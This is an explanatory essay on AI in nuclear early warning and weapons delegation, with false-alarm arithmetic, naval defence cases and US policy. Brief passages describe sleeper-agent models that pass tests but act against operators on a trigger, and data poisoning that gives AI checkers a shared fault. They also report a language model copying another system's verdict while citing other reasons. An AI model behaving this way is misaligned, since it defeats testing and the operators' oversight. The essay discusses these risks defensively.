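Some invented numbers show how much both the second sensor and the prior expectation contribute. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *s* the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm is right is

p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f].

Even an excellent sensor can give mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, and the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, then in a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would raise roughly 100 false alarms and one real one. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

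If a second sensor is equally good and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both report an attack, the warning is correct about 99 per cent of the time. Requiring both to agree has a small drawback, because the pair will miss about 2 per cent of real attacks instead of 1.

This improvement depends almost entirely on the two sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad chip in a computer that handles both signals, makes both sensors falsely report an attack once in 100,000 days. In a million days there would be about ten joint false alarms and one real attack, so a joint alarm would be right only about 9 per cent of the time. The two screens would look the same as they would if the errors were independent.

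The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a leader who thinks the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, perhaps because a war has already begun.

| Chance that the alarm is right | Attack on one day in 1,000,000 | Attack on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors | 99% | 99.999% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 9% | 99% |

The same single alarm is almost certainly false on a quiet day and probably real in a war. A leader who wrongly believes she is at war will treat an alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being real as if it had a 91 per cent chance, and better sensors will not correct her belief. An AI system may contribute to that belief if it has spent the week summarising troop movements as preparations for war. When the alarm sounds, the summary and the sensor will seem to support each other. They do so only if the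 summary was right, and it may have drawn on the same satellites as the alarm.

### Where AI could enter

At the detection stage, a machine-learning model could identify whether a hot spot or a radar echo is a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. A model could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or detect a broken sensor from unusual readings.

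Suppose such a filter makes each sensor ten times less likely to raise a false alarm. On a quiet day, an alarm from a single sensor would then be right 9 per cent of the time instead of 1. But if the two sensors still share the fault that fools both once in 100,000 days, an alarm from both would still be right about 9 per cent of the time, because the filter mostly removes errors that the second sensor would have caught anyway.

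AI could enter next at the fusion stage, where software combines reports from satellites, radars and intelligence. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, has announced plans for tools that would do this and find connections that analysts might miss. The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose at or near this stage. If both signals pass through one program, a fault in that program could affect both. Even if the program produced a false attack warning only once in a million days, a joint alarm from two otherwise independent sensors would be right about half the time instead of 99 per cent.

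Engineers could hardly show that a program fails less than once in a million days. To be 95 per cent confident of that, they would have to watch it run without a failure for about three million days, or more than 8,000 years. They can replay old recordings much faster, but the recordings contain no nuclear attack and none of the faults that nobody has encountered yet.

A language model might summarise the evidence for the president in a few sentences. It could leave out something important, as can the officers who do this today. To guard against this, the president can take five seconds to ask which sensors have detected the missiles themselves and who has spoken to the sensor operators.

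Finally, AI might propose or rank responses, but no sensor can test those recommendations. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by an algorithm. Like the commander's list of strikes on the furniture workshop, such a menu might leave out the option of checking first, in this case by waiting ten minutes for the radars.

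### Two AI checkers

A government worried about errors in one model might buy a second to check it. The arithmetic for the sensors applies here too. If each model raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days and their errors are independent, an alarm from both is right about 99 per cent of the time on a quiet day. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, an alarm from both is right only about 2 per cent of the time, barely better than an alarm from one model.

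Two models could easily share errors on that scale. Their developers may have trained them on the same recorded launches or built both on the same general model. Buying from two companies doesn't prevent this, since the companies may have bought the same data.

Before a crisis, staff can test whether two checkers make the same mistakes. They could run both on 2,000 harmless signals, such as fires, space launches and reflections. If each checker wrongly flags 100 of them and the errors are independent, both should flag about five of the same signals. If both flag 50 of the same signals, the second checker is repeating many of the first one's errors. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because it covers only the kinds of signal that staff thought to include.

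An attacker could give both checkers the same fault by corrupting a data set they both learn from. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists this kind of attack, called data poisoning, among the dangers. The attacker might be able to choose when the fault occurs, and it would then make little sense to describe it as occurring once in 100,000 days.

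Radar is a better check on an AI that reads satellite images than a second AI reading the same images, even if the second AI has a very different design. But the radar's report should reach a person by a route that bypasses the software being checked. In 1979, that route was a call to the sensor sites.

### An experiment in Petrov's position

An undergraduate thesis tested what people do when an AI warning conflicts with evidence they can read for themselves. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 1 minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

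One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher had written its outputs in advance. One of these two groups got a reasonable assessment every time, while the other got one that failed badly, rating the risk as high when the indicators showed it was low. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

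In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a first strike. Among people who had seen the AI perform well throughout, 11 of 35 (31.4 per cent) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8 per cent) among those without AI and 4 of 44 (9.1 per cent) among those who had seen it fail.

The AI's assessment supposedly rested on the same 25 indicators that were on the screen, so participants who treated it as new evidence counted the indicators twice. But they had just watched the AI do well four times in a row, so they had some reason to trust it to read the indicators better than they could. That does not mean a 67 per cent estimate is enough to justify launching a nuclear war.

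The result deserves limited weight. The groups were so small that the true difference between the first two groups could be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percentage points. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and the study tested the effect in only one crisis. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so people might have followed any confident adviser. Petrov also faced a different decision, because he had to judge whether an attack had begun, not whether to start one. Real officers would probably take more care, but they would also be under far more stress and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four rounds.

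Seeing the AI fail once seems to have protected people from trusting a false warning, so showing trainees such a failure could be an inexpensive addition to training. But the experiment included no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. People who had seen it fail might have ignored a correct warning just as readily.

The researcher also gave the test to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Neither launched in the last crisis without AI advice. With advice from the apparently reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave the indicators, not the advice, as its reason. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to withhold the first AI system's verdict from a second one used to check it. The second system may otherwise copy the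 verdict and give other reasons for it, which would make its agreement look independent. The thesis recommends running such systems separately and training them on different data.

### Does AI give a leader time or take it away?

A president may have only a few minutes to understand and choose among responses that could kill millions of people. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that an AI decision-support tool could help him compare the military effects and civilian deaths of different options more carefully than he can today. It accepts that his choices might still be worse than if he had many human advisers and hours or days to decide, but he would have neither in a missile attack.

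Agahi makes a similar case for the earlier stages, arguing that software might recognise the kind of equipment fault that has caused several nuclear false alarms. She adds that detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat. A rocket may be a test or carry a satellite, and telling either from an attack requires political knowledge that the software may lack.

Faster processing should in principle give the leader extra time when a missile is in flight, but Amoroso and colleagues object that someone has to check the output. High accuracy in tests does not show whether a given alarm is one of the rare mistakes, and a learned model can make errors that no person would make. If software saves two minutes of processing but its output takes three minutes to verify, the leader has one minute less than before.

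The objection is strongest against checks that add a step, such as asking the model for its reasons, and weaker against checks that would have happened anyway. The radars report when the missile rises above the horizon, whether an AI or an officer examined the satellite data, so waiting for them adds no new delay. AI could save time safely if officers used it to prepare for the radar report, for example by getting the president to a secure phone sooner. It would be dangerous if officers decided not to wait for the radars because the AI's first assessment was fast and confident.

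Sources also disagree about how much AI is being brought into nuclear decisions and operations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders would face public outcry if they proposed putting AI in charge of nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though it has made some progress in using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

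Both points are reassuring about the launch decision, but less so about the information behind it. Intelligence analysis is one of the Pentagon's priorities for AI, and it strongly influences whether a president expects an attack. In the worked example, that expectation raised the probability that a single alarm was real from 1 to 91 per cent. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told the New York Times that nobody is giving launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch.

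### The 90-second scenario

Reiner was commenting on Chinese fears. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviews with experts and former US officials. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences had written that the United States could cut its decision process from the usual 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by building AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision systems. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) quotes the passage, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保* calls it a hypothetical scenario.

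It is not a measurement of any American system, and CSET found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate US military AI compared with what public sources show. CSET likened their discussions to American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the New York Times investigation included no official statement from Beijing. The investigation also did not show that AI can already find China's hidden or mobile missiles.

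The scenario is also hard to reconcile with the rule about two kinds of sensor. If the 90 seconds began at launch, the president would have to decide before the radars could detect anything, using only satellite data, which in the worked example is right 1 per cent of the time on a quiet day. The baseline of 15 to 30 minutes is longer than the three to seven minutes in Gates's memoir, so the researchers apparently counted more than the president's own deliberation.

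The ninety-second figure makes more sense if it reflects China's fear of an American first strike, because Washington would then have no incoming attack to confirm. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China worries about the United States being able to hit a weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the United States and Russia each deploy around 1,800 and hold thousands in total. A surprise attack that destroyed most of China's missiles would leave it little to retaliate with.

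A false belief about American speed could still change what China does. If its leaders think they might lose their missiles within minutes, they have a reason to disperse the missiles early in a crisis or launch them on less evidence. American satellites would detect the dispersal, and analysts or software might report it as preparation for an attack. Some Chinese military researchers also worry about errors on their own side. Clubic, a French technology site that also summarised the investigation, reports that two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

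### What governments have promised

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Arms Control Association, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). It was the first such agreement between the two countries, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats it as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a launch.

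Little followed. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Xi met Donald Trump in October 2025. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported the following May that no further discussions had taken place. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

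Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. According to 聯合新聞網, the three leaders did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons at the summit.

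The stronger claim concerns a separate conversation between Trump and Xi. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

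The Lima commitment has an agreed text and is limited to nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more, but it rests on one American official's description, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. "Involved" is also a low standard. A president who approves a strike after 90 seconds, based on a summary he cannot check, is involved, and he also has control over the decision in the Lima statement's sense.

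### Making human control verifiable, and longer

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in a long-running US–China dialogue on AI, published proposals in September 2026 to make these promises more precise. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson argues only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

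The hotline would probably help most with a doubtful warning, because the other government has information that no sensor can provide. That government can explain that a rocket was a scientific launch or that a missile test went wrong. It can also lie, so a leader could not treat its word as confirmation. But a call takes only minutes and might persuade her to wait for the radar data.

Verifying the use of AI is much harder. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that before governments use AI in nuclear systems, they should recognise that international agreements are difficult to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what software a command post runs. No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its warning centre, and even if one did, the inspectors would have no way of knowing whether the version they examined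 was still running a week later.

Pravda.Ru lists technical proposals that include physically separating launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI, with one-way links that let data reach the command centre but not return. Such a link would stop a faulty or hacked model from interfering with the launch equipment, but it would still let a false warning reach the command centre.

A state can do more about that problem on its own, without an agreement or an inspector. It can keep at least one kind of sensor whose reports reach a person without passing through the shared software, and rehearse the call to the sensor site. It could also plant false warnings in exercises and record whether anyone makes that call before the simulated president decides. Rivals would have to trust that these measures were in place, but each country would benefit from its own.

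Another approach is to give the president more time. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued for retiring America's land-based missiles partly because their vulnerability puts pressure on a president to launch on a warning that may be false. A less drastic policy would keep the missiles but plan not to fire them until incoming warheads have landed. In the earlier calculation, the president had seven minutes because his response had to be launched within 25, but he may have hours if he relies on submarines instead.

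Opponents reply that an enemy who knew the United States would wait before retaliating could destroy its silos before their missiles were launched, and might be more tempted to try. The attack could also kill the president or cut his communications, so the policy needs successors and communication links that would survive it. Waiting would be riskier for a country with few submarines, or with submarines it thinks its rival can find. If a country can accept these risks, waiting gives it a check that does not depend on any sensor or model, because within about half an hour of a false alarm everyone can see that nothing has exploded.

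## Letting a machine act within limits set in advance

The crew of a warship has much less time to check a warning than a government with submarines, which can wait half an hour to see whether a missile warning was false. A cruise missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second may come over the ship's radar horizon only 27 kilometres away, leaving the crew 90 seconds to respond. At 900 metres a second, they would have 30 seconds. Navies therefore let some defensive weapons fire by themselves. This is bounded delegation, in which people let a machine act without approving each case, within limits they have set beforehand.

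### Setting the limits

Suppose a frigate with an automatic gun is about to cross open water where a militia has been firing missiles at ships. The captain first chooses a task narrow enough that someone can later check whether the machine did it correctly, such as "Shoot down missiles that are about to hit this ship." "Protect the convoy" would be too broad, because people could disagree about whether it includes firing at a fishing boat that came too close.

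She then limits the gun to firing at objects that are flying below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres a second and straight at the ship, which airliners don't do over open sea. It may fire only within five kilometres and only during the six hours of the crossing. After three engagements it stops until an officer resets it. She keeps these limits tight because nobody can call back a shell, but she lets the software release decoys more freely because a wasted decoy rarely harms anyone.

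Engineers have tested the gun inside these limits by flying target drones at a ship at various speeds, two at a time, and with a friendly helicopter nearby. If they tested it only in winds below 40 knots, 40 knots becomes another limit.

The captain also needs a rule for unclear cases. If an object meets only two of the three flight conditions, or the radar develops a fault, the gun keeps tracking but holds its fire and alerts an officer. Doing nothing is not always safe, however. For example, a drone that loses its radio link can't stop in mid-air, so somebody has to choose in advance where it will go.

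During the crossing, an officer monitors the gun and checks whether conditions still match what the captain assumed. He does not approve individual shots, but he can revoke the permission by switching the gun off. The permission also expires after six hours, so that the gun does not stay on because nobody remembered to switch it off.

Under this arrangement, people use their judgement when they set the limits rather than when the machine acts. A captain can set the limits for an automatic gun at noon, with test reports and a legal adviser beside her, instead of deciding at night, with 20 seconds left, whether to fire. But she has to judge situations that have not happened yet. If she forgets that a friendly jet with a broken radio might approach low and fast, nobody will check the jet before the gun fires.

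### When a check is worth the delay

Let *q* be the probability that the machine's action is wrong, and *h* the probability that it is still wrong after a person has checked it. A wrong action costs *L*, and waiting for the check costs *D*. Acting at once has an expected cost of *q*·*L*, and checking first has an expected cost of *h*·*L* + *D*. Delegation is therefore better only when

(q − h)·L < D.

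The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the harm that the delay causes.

In an invented example for the frigate, one engagement in 200 would hit something harmless (*q* = 0.005), and an officer's check would lower this to one in 1,000 (*h* = 0.001). A wrong engagement kills 100 people on average. Waiting 15 seconds for the officer raises the chance that a missile hits the ship by 10 percentage points, and a hit kills 40 sailors, so the expected loss from waiting, *D*, is 4 lives. The check would save (0.005 − 0.001) × 100 = 0.4 lives per engagement but lose 4, so the captain should let the gun fire by itself.

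*D* must be an average over all engagements, including false alarms, in which waiting does no harm. It must also include cases in which the officer wrongly stops a correct shot. If the officer has so little time that he approves whatever the screen shows, as the Patriot crews more or less did in 2003, *h* equals *q* and the check prevents nothing.

The captain cannot rely on this calculation when nobody knows *q*. Suppose the frigate leaves open water for a narrow strait with an airport on one shore and friendly jets overhead. The engineers have never tested the gun in such traffic. If *q* is still 0.005, the captain should delegate. If it has risen to 0.10 and an officer's check could lower it to 0.02, the check saves 8 lives per engagement and loses 4, so she should keep it. She has no data showing which case she is in, so any value she put into the formula would be a guess.

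Statistics give a rough idea of how much testing delegation requires. If a machine makes no errors in *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that *q* is below about 3/*n*. To be confident that *q*·*L* is less than *D*, which justifies delegation even if a person would have caught every error, they need about

n = 3·L / D

tests without an error. For the frigate in open water, that is 3 × 100 / 4 = 75 tests, which a navy can afford. If a wrong action costs a million times as much as the delay, they need three million, all in conditions like those the machine will meet.

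The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but a machine that mistakes one low-flying jet for a missile will probably mistake the next one too. This is why the captain capped the number of engagements. Three wrong engagements cause a loss of at most three times *L*, whatever the value of *q*.

The Pentagon has put more weight on *D*. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone systems to operators faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The decision rule requires the same comparison. But the memorandum also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If approvals need no explanation, approving is easier than rejecting. The memorandum covers how systems get approved for service and doesn't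 change the rules for operating them.

### Guns that defend ships

Automated air defence is the closest precedent for letting AI take part in targeting, according to War on the Rocks, because it can complete an engagement without human intervention. It does so only within narrow parameters that people set in advance.

The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a gun with its own radar that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles within about a mile. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in about five seconds, so nobody could usefully approve each shot. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used a Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea.

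Defending a ship against missiles is well suited to a machine acting within preset limits. Radar can measure speed, height and course directly, and few harmless objects fly at a ship the way a missile does. Engineers can test the system repeatedly with drones that imitate missiles. The crew also doesn't need to know what the enemy intended, because a missile launched by mistake is just as dangerous.

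Refusing to delegate can be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Delegation has also caused accidents. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. A Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing a practice target, apparently because an officer ordered it to fire while the plane was still in range. Both airmen ejected and survived. In both accidents the gun probably worked as its engineers intended, but the people using it had overlooked that its limits allowed it to fire at the chaff or the plane.

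### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment called TCAS, which gets the altitude of nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are about to collide, their units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. On most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they must start it at once without working out whether it is right, so in practice they leave the judgement to the machine.

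On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a cargo Boeing with two pilots were on a collision course at the same altitude above Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two screens. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines, so colleagues in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him.

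The air traffic controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he did not know about the TCAS commands. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

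The planes would very probably have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, and the controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. German investigators found that the rules about which instruction had priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in a similar conflict 17 months earlier. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

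A last-moment human override can therefore be worse than no override when the machine's plan depends on everyone following it. People who delegate to a machine have to decide beforehand whose instruction to follow when the machine and a human disagree, and everyone affected has to know that decision. Following the machine is a good choice for TCAS because it has precise altitudes, both crews want to avoid a collision, and both aircraft carry compatible equipment.

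### Why a standoff is different

Suppose two countries' warships face each other in disputed waters, and one switches on the radar it uses to aim its missiles. The ship may be practising, giving a warning or preparing to fire. A machine can measure the signal very precisely, but the right response depends on what the other captain intends, and the same signal fits all three possibilities.

A machine could still exactly follow a limit such as "fire if the aiming radar stays on for 60 seconds", but nobody can test whether 60 seconds of radar means an attack. Engineers would need many comparable cases in which they knew the other captain's intention. Past standoffs are few and differ from one another, and the next captain may behave differently because he has guessed the limit. So *q* has no measured value, while *L* may include a war. *D* is often small as well, since governments in a standoff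 can usually talk for a few more hours. The rule then favours keeping the decision with people, although the ship's gun can still defend the ship against a missile already in the air.

A similar difficulty arises with some lawful strikes. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. In the article's example, a commander is a legitimate target but is also in secret talks with a faction that may agree to a ceasefire. Killing him would probably end the talks. Planners could set a limit on expected civilian deaths in advance, but they could hardly list every lawful strike that would be a political mistake.

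### Cutting off a hacked computer

Letting a machine act on its own is much easier to justify when someone can undo the action. Suppose security software at a headquarters detects a computer sending thousands of files to an unknown address at night, and disconnects it from the network. If the transfer was only a backup, an administrator reconnects the computer in the morning and someone loses an hour's work. If an intruder was sending the files, every minute of waiting would have let them reach more machines.

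Even a rather inaccurate system can pass the test when its actions are easy to reverse, because *L* is then small. If the software is wrong 30 per cent of the time, an analyst would lower this to 5 per cent, and a wrong disconnection loses staff one hour of work, the analyst's check saves a quarter of an hour on average. If waiting ten minutes for the analyst would add an average of 20 hours to the clean-up, the headquarters should let the software act.

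Disconnecting a computer is reversible only if its effects can also be undone. Reconnecting the computer that runs the air-defence display does not help if a missile arrived while it was off. An attacker might also provoke disconnections to shut the headquarters down. The staff could therefore let the software disconnect at most five computers an hour, and none on a list of essential machines.

### How limits stop working

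#### Crossing a limit without noticing

Software that compares the wind with the 40-knot limit cannot detect a change that nobody thought to measure. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, they may still be attacking a permitted type of target inside the permitted area, even though the formation that a person chose no longer exists. The brigade could prevent this by adding a rule that the drones return if they cannot find the formation.

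#### Gradual widening

After a month without accidents, the frigate's captain might extend the range at which the gun may fire from five kilometres to ten. Her successor might raise the cap from three engagements to six, then add small boats to the permitted targets because one has attacked another ship. Each change looks reasonable, but the gun was tested only against missiles within five kilometres.

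NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. The revision anticipates this kind of shift, from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The passage describes a possible future without authorising it, but people who later want to widen a limit could cite it.

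An expiry date and new tests for each extension would replace this drift with deliberate decisions. They would also require people to keep monitoring the system. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey does not establish how common the problem is. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten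 posts by February 2026.

#### Deception

An enemy who learns the frigate's limits can exploit them. He might send three cheap drones that imitate missiles, wait until the gun has used up its three engagements, and then fire a real missile. Keeping the limits secret makes this harder, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the limits are sensible.

A more serious deception can make the tests unreliable. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns of "sleeper agents", models that somebody has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. The formula for the number of tests assumes that a machine behaves in the field as it did in testing. If an enemy has tampered with the machine in this way, that assumption is false, and even three million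 perfect tests would not show that the machine is safe to use.

#### Two machines responding to each other

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon apparently let software set their prices for a biology textbook. One program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first. Each pair of changes multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27,

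and the book eventually cost more than 23 million dollars. Each rule made sense to the seller who used it.

Armed forces could get into the same kind of loop. If one side's machine responds with *a* times the force of each action it faces, and the other side's machine responds with *b* times, the exchange grows whenever *a*·*b* is greater than 1. A government may set *a* slightly below 1 so that it always responds with a little less force, but the exchange can still escalate if its opponent has chosen a large enough *b*. The government does not know *b*, and its engineers probably tested the machine against targets that did not respond.

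A cap on the number of automatic responses would break the loop. After two exchanges, for example, the machine would stop until an officer reset it. The opponent might attack during the pause, so the cap suits jamming or cyber operations better than missile defence.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Like the UN's expert group, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system can engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

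Much of the directive amounts to bounded delegation. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching it on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, such as the Phalanx, do not need these reviews.

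The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. In the article's interpretation, the policy does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the article notes that the Pentagon has never directly stated that it does not deploy them.

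Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on procedure as much as on engineering. The arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. A change in procedure could therefore make the Altius an autonomous weapon without any change to the machine.

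### Approval without control

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive covers weapons but leaves out decision-support systems, which are software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to an assumption that a person's approval preserves human judgement. In their view, the software has shaped the decision before the person sees it.

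The gap matters most when the two kinds of system work together. Suppose a platform like Maven nominates a vehicle, an operator clicks "accept", and a semi-autonomous missile hits it. Under the directive, the operator selected the target. If she would have accepted any nomination, the software made the selection in practice. Yet the directive required tests and reviews only for the missile. Software that plans and carries out several steps by itself could make the boundary harder to draw, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place such systems.

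In September 2026, five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university testified about these problems at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission, a body in the US House of Representatives, examines human rights but cannot advance bills. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

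Two of the witnesses represented organisations that campaign on this issue, and testimony offers arguments rather than measurements. But the warning fits the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" and the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name. It also means that counting approvals is a poor way to compare how much control different arrangements give people. The frigate's captain approves no shots, but she may have more control than a reviewer who approves a thousand targets without time to examine them, because she chose the limits, has evidence that the gun works inside them and can switch it off.

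Decision-support systems are already subject to some rules, which a critic could cite against the proposed extension. The law of war applies to every strike, and the Pentagon has had six principles for responsible AI since 2021. Those principles are weaker than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the Government Accountability Office's review, told KJZZ that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. A better objection is that "decision-support system" also describes software for weather forecasts and fuel schedules, and a senior review of every update to all of it would take years. The Pentagon could avoid this by extending the directive only to software that nominates targets or recommends force.

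### The 2026 revision and Congress

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the purpose is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

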